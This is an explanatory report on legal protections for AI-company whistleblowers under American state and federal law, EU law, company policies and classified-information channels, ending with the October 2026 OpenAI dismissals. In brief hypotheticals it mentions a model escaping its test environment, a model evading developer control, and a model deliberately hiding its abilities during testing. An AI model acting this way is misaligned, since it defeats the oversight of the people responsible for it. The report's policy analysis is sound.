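New York's general whistleblower law protects employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though they usually have to try to tell the employer first. Illinois has also protected employees who report such dangers since January 2025, although Sayidali and her colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. An engineer in an AI company's New York office may be better protected than a colleague in San Francisco who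 reports the same thing.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models that takes effect in January 2027, relies on existing state law to protect whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Illinois employees who report a serious danger likewise have protection without SB 315, their state's new AI safety law. Both acts still help staff indirectly by giving companies new duties, because an employee who reports a breach of those duties is reporting lawbreaking.

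### Contracts that block reports to the SEC

Most whistleblower laws help people after an employer has punished them. Since 2011, SEC rule 21F-17 has let the agency act earlier, by penalising a company just for using, or threatening to enforce, an agreement that impedes reports of possible securities violations. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts was based on this rule.

The rule covers companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty. J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid that penalty over agreements with customers rather than staff.

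The rule covers only securities violations, which is its main weakness for AI safety. An engineer could use it to report that a company had lied to investors about a dangerous model, but if the company had been honest with investors about the danger, there might be no violation to report. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would help its staff somewhat, because Sarbanes-Oxley would then protect those who reported shareholder fraud.

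### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 was written for AI companies, and its whistleblower protections took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed this threshold, OpenAI and xAI, though there are probably more now.

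The law specially protects *covered employees*, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These incidents include some thefts of model weights, so LawAI thinks a court might count everyone who works on information security as covered. A stricter court might include only a few members of the safety team.

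A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
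- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but the threshold of harm is very high. LawAI points out that a danger likely to kill 49 people would not qualify, and that hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they happened separately. The law also does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs. An engineer who warned that criminals could use a model to break banks' encryption might therefore have no protection under this part of the law, however large the likely losses.

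SB 53 also creates new legal duties, so other employees have more violations to report. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer commits to a test in its framework and managers skip it, the company has broken the law. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports this to a government agency, including those who don't work on safety. Employees have fewer violations to report if their company commits to little in its framework.

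### Who can receive a report in California

A covered employee with a concern about catastrophic risk can go to:

- the state attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

Reporters and outside evaluators are not on the list. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

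Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation's findings and actions. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

SB 53's anonymous reporting channel is better than a hotline that nobody has to answer, but the anonymity is fragile. The law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person, and if only a few dozen employees can use the channel, a detailed complaint may reveal who wrote it. An employee who has read about OpenAI's leak-tracing tool may not want to risk using it.

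If the company retaliates, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating before the case is over. The maximum state fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes, but a lawsuit by the employee could cost it far more.

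State secrecy could weaken these protections. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. If the NSA hired an AI company for code-breaking research under a contract that forbade staff to discuss the research with state officials, the company could argue that its engineers had lost the right to report concerns about it to California's attorney general.

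From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of covered employees' reports. These summaries could provide the first official count of how often AI staff use a legal channel, though they will not include complaints made only within a company.

### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as employees. Lawmakers narrowed the bill in early September 2025, shortly before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes intended to "address opposition concerns". It also warns that some supporters might not have had time to update their positions.

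Some of those supporters were unhappy with the result. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that the protection now covered only certain people and certain catastrophic threats. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the change threatened transparency. Both had good reason to object, because AI companies use contractors for much of their safety testing, and the governor's expert group had recommended protecting contractors.

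The amendments narrowed parts of SB 53 but broadened its definition of a critical risk. AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* describes an early version that set the threshold at 100 deaths, and the final law lowered it to 50.

SB 53 lets covered employees report a catastrophic risk before it hurts anyone, so the San Francisco Public Press overstates the law's limits when its comparison of whistleblower laws lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but the law uses that term to determine which employees it covers and what companies must report. Rosenberg also overlooks the law's reasonable-cause standard in complaining that employees must be able to "demonstrably prove" how much damage a risk would cause.

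Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly against companies, which were worried about their trade secrets. This is a weak reason to leave out contractors. Protected reports go to officials and managers, and California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so they would not normally reveal a secret to competitors.

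A better defence of leaving contractors out of SB 53 is that Governor Newsom might have vetoed a broader bill, as he had vetoed the much broader SB 1047 the year before, and the protections SB 53 does give would then have been lost. But nobody has shown that he would have vetoed SB 53 if it had covered contractors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told the Public Press he could not remember the details of the late changes.

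### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says that AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements were discouraging people from taking concerns to the federal government.

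The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

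Staff would need only a reasonable belief that they were describing one of these things. They could tell a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the power to act.

This is much broader than SB 53. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so the engineer worried about banks' encryption would have a good claim. It would probably also have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner for the memo he sent to OpenAI's board about foreign theft, but not for the planning document he sent to outside researchers. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than SB 53, partly because it covers more people and disclosures while protecting companies' legitimate secrets.

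Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They fear that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new committee.

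This is less serious than it sounds, since under the reasonable-belief standard an employee could be wrong about the response and still be protected. The phrase is more of a problem for the first person to notice a danger, because someone who tells a manager about it the same day can hardly claim that the company has already failed to respond. Gitau and colleagues suggest deleting the phrase, which would leave the test that has protected federal employees for decades.

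They also note that the bill doesn't cover violations of state law. To be protected, an employee who told a federal agency that a company had ignored its SB 53 framework would also need to show a federal violation or a serious danger.

### Remedies and forced arbitration

A whistleblower who won under S. 1792 would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and spent two years out of work could receive $1.6 million in back pay before interest. The engineer would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department did not decide the case within 180 days, the engineer could take it to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

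The time limit that Gitau and colleagues consider generous, normally six years, applies to the court case. For the first complaint, the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline, so an engineer who waited longer might also lose the right to sue.

The bill would also override contracts that require staff to take disputes to *arbitration*, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Arbitration is often quicker than a trial, but the proceedings are usually closed to the public, so other employees may never hear about the retaliation.

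Under the bill, as in California, a whistleblower would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. This matters because an employer can nearly always give another reason. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if she could show that her warnings qualified for protection and played a part in her firing, the bill would require OpenAI to produce strong evidence for its explanation.

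### Three gaps in the federal proposals

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support the bill but identify three ways it and similar proposals would leave people unprotected. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

They worry most that the proposals would do little for someone who has not yet spoken. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could still ask every employee to sign one that seemed to forbid such reports. They cite the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they cannot be enforced. They want Congress to copy rule 21F-17 and make such agreements themselves illegal. SB 53 already does this for covered employees in California, although the penalties are small.

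The proposals also leave out people the company does not pay. An academic who tests a model for free, or an employee of an independent evaluator, may discover that a company has misreported its results. The company can't fire that person, but it can cut off access to the model or threaten to sue. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. This would not help independent researchers who test public models without such an agreement.

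The last gap is that S. 1792 does not mention shares, and the shares an engineer loses may be worth much more than double back pay. A court might count them as compensation, or it might find the value of a private company's shares too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that explicitly bans companies from taking back equity as retaliation.

That sentence alone might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing his shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, not by reporting anything. To protect someone in his position, Congress would also have to ban such agreements.

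Visa rules also put pressure on foreign staff. An engineer on an H-1B work visa who loses a job usually has no more than 60 days to find another employer, change immigration status or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to forbid retaliation that affects a person's visa, and to let courts step in early. A back-pay award several years later would do little for someone who had already had to leave.

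### Where the federal bills stand

S. 1792 was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed almost the same protections as S. 1792 in an amendment to the annual defence bill. S. 1792 already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment strengthens it by adding them. Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, but senators propose hundreds of amendments to it each year, and most fail. The House text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, so the amendment could not have become law before then.

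In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a more ambitious House proposal, the Great American AI Act, for comment before formally introducing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues praise it less than the other two proposals. For three years, it would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards.

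This could leave whistleblowers better or worse off. Section 1102.5 applies to every industry, so it would probably survive, but it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. If Congress replaced SB 53's duties with weaker ones, less of the conduct Californians might report would be illegal. Whistleblower groups argued similarly in a December 2025 letter that blocking state laws would remove AI safety standards that Congress had not replaced (Transparency International U.S., 2025). A federal law with equally strict duties and S. 1792's protections would be a clear improvement, especially for staff in states with weak laws.

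### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since 2 August 2026. It protects a much wider group than any of the American laws, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, suppliers' staff and job applicants. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect relatives, although couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

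The directive protects reports of breaches rather than of dangers in general. This limit matters less than in the United States because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. A company that knows about such a risk and does nothing is probably breaking the law. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking them.

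Staff can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach has to prove that it had another reason.

Unlike the American laws and bills described here, the directive can also protect people who go to the press. They must reasonably believe that their information is true, and one of these conditions must apply:

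- they have reported the breach to an authority, and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases;
- they reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
- they reasonably believe that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably not work, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

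An engineer who found that a company was about to release a model it could not control would have a strong case under the second condition. The three-month wait would be a serious problem for someone with a less urgent concern, because AI companies can test and release a new model in that time.

The AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, but the whistleblower directive works through each member state's law. A researcher in Dublin could use that protection against an American employer. A researcher in San Francisco could send information to the AI Office, but probably couldn't rely on European law to challenge a dismissal. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which is outside the EU, but British law has long protected workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law.

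### The companies' own policies

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns in January 2026. According to AIWI, it was then the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had described its policy and promised to publish it.

AIWI found several weaknesses in OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. The ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise rather than a legal duty. The policy does not clearly separate investigators from the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives. OpenAI might also be able to keep an investigation out of court by claiming it was confidential legal advice.

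The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, scores companies on whether they say clearly that their secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven each, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies zero. These scores measure what companies have published, not how they treat people who complain. A company that scored zero might treat its whistleblowers well, but its employees would have no written promise to rely on.

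The companies have been less keen on legal duties. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. But Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, after giving technical advice on the bill.

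Voluntary whistleblowing policies are most useful for concerns that the law doesn't cover. An engineer in Texas could use one to report a danger that breaks no law and might kill ten people. But a company can change its policy, and the company itself decides whether its managers have violated it. It could make the policy more credible by writing it into employment contracts that staff can enforce in court.

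### One warning under each set of rules

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company has good evidence that a model due for release could help an amateur make a nerve agent and kill more than 50 people. The company has told its investors about the danger, followed its published framework and broken no American law. Managers know about the danger but plan to release the model anyway. The engineer warns one of the government authorities permitted under the relevant rules, and the company fires the engineer for it.

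| Rules | Would they protect the engineer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rule 21F-17 and Sarbanes-Oxley | No | The report does not concern fraud or another securities violation |
| California's section 1102.5 | No | The engineer is not reporting lawbreaking |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the engineer's job includes managing critical safety risks | The danger is large enough and involves a chemical weapon |
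| New York's general law, on which the RAISE Act relies | Yes | It covers serious dangers to the public, and the managers already know |
| Illinois's general law, with or without SB 315 | Yes | It covers serious dangers that an employee reports in good faith |
| S. 1792 and the similar defence-bill amendment | Probably, if Congress passes either | The engineer reasonably believes the company has not responded appropriately |
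| The Great American AI Act | Not as a draft | Its protections would depend on the final wording |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably, if the engineer works in the EU | Ignoring the risk would probably breach the AI Act |
| The company's own policy | Only if the company keeps its promise, or a court treats it as binding | A voluntary policy may not be a contract |

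## What protection remains when the information is classified

If the government classified the test that linked a model to nerve agents, the engineer could legally warn far fewer people. Telling an official who lacks a clearance can be a crime, even if state law designates that official to receive reports of AI dangers. Congress and the White House have made separate rules for people who work with classified information, which protect reports to certain officials and congressional committees but never to the press.

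AI company staff may soon need the whistleblower protections that cover classified information. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. By December, the NSA was considering security clearances for some AI research. Staff on a classified project would usually count as government contractor employees, whom Congress did not fully protect until 2018.

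### How to report a classified danger

Suppose an AI company does secret code-breaking research for the NSA. An engineer on the project discovers that a model escaped its test environment and that managers hid this from the agency. The engineer can first tell a more senior manager who has the right clearance and a need to know. If that seems hopeless, the engineer can go to an *inspector general*, an official who investigates waste and wrongdoing at a government agency.

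The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets people reach Congress through an inspector general. The U.S. Code sets out the current steps:

1. The engineer sends a written complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general, who handles complaints about the NSA, or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all the intelligence agencies.
2. Once the engineer confirms an intention to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible.
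3. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the engineer can contact the committees directly. The engineer must first notify the agency head and get instructions on how to do this securely.

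A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within three weeks. But the law sets no deadline for the instructions in the last step, and courts cannot review how officials handle a complaint. The engineer can at least tell a member of either committee that they filed a complaint and when.

This route is only for an *urgent concern*. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, lists three kinds:

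- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operations of a federal intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security;
- a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or the deliberate withholding of important facts;
- a reprisal, or the threat of one, against someone who reported an urgent concern.

Differences of opinion about public policy do not count. Until December 2022, the first kind also had to involve classified information. The official edition of the Code still has the older wording in its main text and gives the change in its notes, so an engineer who reads it without a lawyer could easily apply the wrong test.

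Congress wrote this test for intelligence agencies, and it fits AI companies badly. A model's escape during NSA research would probably qualify. But if the company planned to sell the same model to the public, officials could call the sale a commercial decision, not an intelligence activity. The engineer could still tell an inspector general about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and the law against retaliation would cover that report, but no deadline would force anyone to tell Congress.

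Since December 2024, people without a security clearance have also been able to give classified information to an intelligence agency's inspector general without breaking secrecy laws, if they follow the security rules. This change could help an engineer who saw a test result before the government classified it. The change does not allow anyone to keep classified documents at home.

### Protection from dismissal

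Despite its name, the 1998 act created a procedure but offered no specific protection from reprisals, as DeVine points out. President Obama added protections in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbade agencies to punish intelligence employees or revoke their clearances for making proper reports. Congress wrote similar rules into law in 2014 and extended the ban on dismissal to contractors' staff in January 2018. Edward Snowden had said in 2013 that the official channels would not protect a contractor like him.

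The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* now extends the ban to contractors of six named agencies, including the NSA and CIA, and of any other agency that the president designates as mainly doing intelligence work. An AI engineer's protection could therefore depend on which agency signed the contract. The Commerce Department's AI testing office is not one of the six. Other federal laws protect staff of ordinary government contractors who report serious dangers related to their contracts, but those laws give no extra right to disclose classified information.

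The law also forbids a company from punishing an engineer at an agency official's request, unless the official gave an order that left the company no choice and had the authority to give it. An NSA official who wanted a troublesome engineer off a project would therefore have a reason to phrase the request as an order.

Enforcement is mostly up to the executive branch. An inspector general can find that an agency retaliated and recommend a remedy, but under Directive 19 the agency head only has to consider it. Employees and contractors can then ask for an outside review, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community decides whether to convene a panel of three inspectors general. Under the U.S. Code, the panel has 270 days to finish and can only make recommendations, and the agency head has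 90 days to respond. The outside review can therefore add almost a year to the agency's own, and the engineer might still get no remedy.

### Losing a clearance

Engineers need a clearance to do classified work, so an agency can end an engineer's job by removing the clearance. The law forbids agencies to do this in retaliation for a lawful report, including to contractors of any agency. But the U.S. Code lets an agency suspend a clearance for up to a year during an investigation, with no appeal. Many AI engineers would find another job before the year ended, and the agency would never have to justify the suspension.

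If the agency revokes the clearance, the engineer can appeal within the agency and then to the Director of National Intelligence. The engineer has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The agency wins if it would more likely than not have revoked the clearance anyway, whereas California's SB 53 requires much stronger evidence from employers. The reviewers must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat. An engineer who wins the appeal can receive back pay and up to $300,000 in damages, but the federal law does not mention shares.

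The engineer cannot normally take the matter to court, largely because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record among other things, and then dismissed him because the job required one. The Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. It held that the executive branch should judge who might betray a secret, unless Congress specifically provided otherwise.

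Judges have applied the Egan ruling to people who say they were whistleblowers, though Egan himself was not one. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a contractor's former employee who claimed retaliation under the False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government. The court refused to hear the claim because it involved a clearance. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another appeals court rejected a similar suit from a former Homeland Security employee who had complained of disability discrimination.

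Gilchrist (2017) argues that judges are able to decide whether an agency retaliated, as they regularly do for other employers. The difficulty is separating the agency's motive from its security judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is "Prohibited"* describes a case in which an employee of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency claimed that it had revoked his clearance for unconstitutional reasons. The judge replied that he could not test this claim without reviewing the decision itself.

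In 2012, a federal appeals court in Washington found a partial solution by allowing a claim against colleagues who had reported an employee to security officials, if they had acted in retaliation and knew the report was false. The same approach might help an AI engineer whose manager had invented a security violation. It would not help if the manager had reported a real but trivial one, such as taking a phone into a secure room.

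### Inspectors general can lose their jobs too

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community works under the general supervision of the Director of National Intelligence, who can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests. The director must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. Only the president can remove the inspector general, and the president must give the committees detailed reasons 30 days beforehand, according to the U.S. Code.

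Such notice requirements have given inspectors general little protection from President Trump. In April 2020 he announced the removal of Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence inspector general, and put him on leave immediately. Congress responded by restricting leave during the 30-day notice period. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the required notice, including the one at the Defense Department who would have received the NSA engineer's complaint. That September a judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

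Career investigators can still do honest work after their inspector general has gone, but an engineer deciding whether to come forward has to guess how the next one will treat a complaint that embarrasses the White House.

### Thomas Drake

After the attacks of September 2001, Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, believed the agency was spying on Americans illegally and wasting more than $1 billion on a data-analysis programme called Trailblazer. He told his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators. He then helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate a complaint from three former NSA employees and a congressional aide. The resulting report, finished in December 2004, supported much of their criticism of Trailblazer, but it was classified.

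Drake later contacted a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. He said he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten offences that carried up to 35 years in prison. Five were Espionage Act charges for keeping secret documents, not for leaking them. His lawyers said that some of the documents were connected with the help he had given the inspector general. The case collapsed just before the trial in June 2011. Drake pleaded guilty to a minor offence, misusing a government computer, and received a year's probation.

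Drake had been talking to a reporter, and investigators were looking for leakers, so his case is a less clear example of prosecution for using official channels than people often suggest. But John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped the Justice Department identify Drake. If that is true, Drake's cooperation exposed him to prosecution.

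Newer laws would not necessarily have saved Drake, because Directive 19 and the later statutes restrict employers but not prosecutors. An AI engineer who wanted to avoid his difficulties would do best to leave the test records in place and tell the inspector general where they are.

### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence official complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. Atkinson decided within 14 days that the complaint was credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, then had seven days to send it to Congress.

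Maguire instead consulted the White House, which told him that executive privilege covered much of the complaint. On 3 September the Justice Department advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president was not part of the intelligence community and the phone call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson disagreed. He told the committees that a complaint existed, without describing its contents, and they demanded to see it. Maguire handed it over on 25 September, 44 days after the official filed it.

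The channel eventually worked. Congress saw the complaint and the House impeached Trump, without the official having to leak anything. This was partly because Atkinson was willing to defy his superiors and the Democrats who ran the House had strong reasons to pursue the matter. Trump removed Atkinson seven months later, after the Senate acquitted him of the impeachment charges. Politicians and news sites also circulated the name of a man they believed was the whistleblower. The law forbids only the inspector general to reveal a whistleblower's name, and it allows limited exceptions.

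Congress corrected one fault in March 2022 by giving inspectors general the final say on which complaints are urgent. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from a government watchdog group, had urged this change. The Justice Department could no longer overrule an inspector general on that question, as it had in 2019. An agency head who refused to forward a complaint would be breaking the law, but the whistleblower still couldn't ask a judge to intervene.

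### The argument for closed channels

The government defends this system as a way to correct mistakes without revealing secrets to its enemies. An engineer in one compartment may not know that another team has already fixed a fault, or that describing it would help an attacker. An investigator with clearance can check both. DeVine adds that a trusted channel also protects secrets, because fewer people take their concerns outside it.

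This argument supports having closed channels more strongly than it supports having only closed channels. Congress can know about a problem for years without the public finding out. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not explain why without revealing secrets. The public did not learn that the NSA was collecting records of their phone calls until Snowden leaked the evidence two years later.

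### What an AI researcher would lack

Classification would change whom an engineer could consult and whom they could warn. In the table, the engineer wants to share the full result of a failed safety test.

| Recipient | If the result is only confidential to the company | If the result is classified |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Normally allowed | Only members with a clearance and a need to know |
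| The engineer's own lawyer | Normally allowed | Only a lawyer whom the government has cleared and authorised |
| California's attorney general | Protected if it concerns lawbreaking or a risk that SB 53 covers | Only with the federal government's permission |
| An intelligence agency's inspector general | Allowed | Allowed through a secure channel |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Only with the company's permission | Only with a clearance, a need to know and the government's permission |
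| A reporter | Could lead to dismissal or a lawsuit | Could lead to prison |

The biggest loss might be expert advice. An inspector general's staff know how to investigate a false invoice, but few could tell whether a model had deliberately hidden its abilities during a test. The company's own researchers would probably be the most qualified people with access to the evidence, and the company could tell the inspector general that the engineer had misread the evidence.

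S. 1792, the proposed AI whistleblower law, would add little protection when the information is classified. The bill does not mention classified information and protects only a "lawful act", so whom an engineer could tell would still depend on secrecy rules. The bill covers disclosures to any member of Congress, but an engineer who gave classified test results to a member outside the intelligence committees could not be sure that this was lawful.

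S. 1792 would let a cleared engineer go to court if a company cut their pay after a proper report. It would probably not help if the NSA withdrew the engineer's clearance first. The company could say it dismissed the engineer because they were no longer allowed to do the job, and *Egan* would make it hard for a jury to examine why the clearance was withdrawn. The Supreme Court left Congress free to change that rule, but the bill does not.

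### Proposals for classified AI dangers

Congress could start by copying a law it passed in 1999 for the Energy Department, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories. That law, the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, allows employees and contractors in the department's defence work to give classified evidence to members and cleared staff of the committees that oversee it, the department's inspector general or the FBI. The inspector general must help them do this safely. If a contractor retaliates, the department can order it to stop and sue if it refuses.

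The law might already protect some contractors who test AI models for nuclear risks. But it covers only evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority and false statements to Congress. A version for AI would also have to cover evidence of serious danger to the public.

**Cleared safety staff in Congress.** Congress could hire a small team of AI specialists with clearances to examine test records for any committee that needed them. POGO wants intelligence whistleblowers to be able to approach other committees responsible for the subject. For AI, these would include the Senate Commerce Committee, which may not know what the intelligence committees have learned. Agencies would object that more people would know each secret. Ten specialists would add little to the risk of a leak if hundreds of officials and engineers already had access.

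A single inspector general for AI could take complaints about classified AI work at any agency or contractor, so protection would no longer depend on who had signed the contract. The office could employ people able to rerun a disputed test. But the president could dismiss this inspector general too. Congress could reduce that problem by giving the job to the Government Accountability Office, because only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. The office also already has cleared staff.

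Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. Anyone with authorised access to the information can challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel. But the ban is weak because it depends on motive, and an official who wants to hide a failed test can nearly always find a genuine security reason to classify it as well.

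A stronger rule would not depend on motive. An agency that classified evidence of a serious danger from an AI model could be required to publish a short statement within 30 days, saying what kind of danger it was and whether the public was already using the model. People could then learn that a model had failed a chemical-weapons test without learning how to make the weapon. For code-breaking, even a short statement might help attackers, so the agency could be allowed to delay publication if it told the cleared staff in Congress immediately and justified the delay to them every few months.

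## Who should be allowed to receive a disclosure: regulators, outside evaluators or the press

AI researchers may not know whom they are allowed to tell, even when nothing is classified. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They replied that they had followed the company's working norms, and that two of them had talked to outsiders because their jobs required it.

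### The October dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the breach independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, was also trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable by people. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

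On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI answered the next day that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The fullest comparison of the two accounts is Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

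| | OpenAI, as of 9 October | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason for the dismissals** | A pattern of misconduct, with several violations | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests |
| **The rules** | Clear | OpenAI was still writing them during the Hugging Face investigation |
| **Korbak's contact with METR** | Did not publicly link the dismissals to it | OpenAI told him it was the reason, but never in writing |
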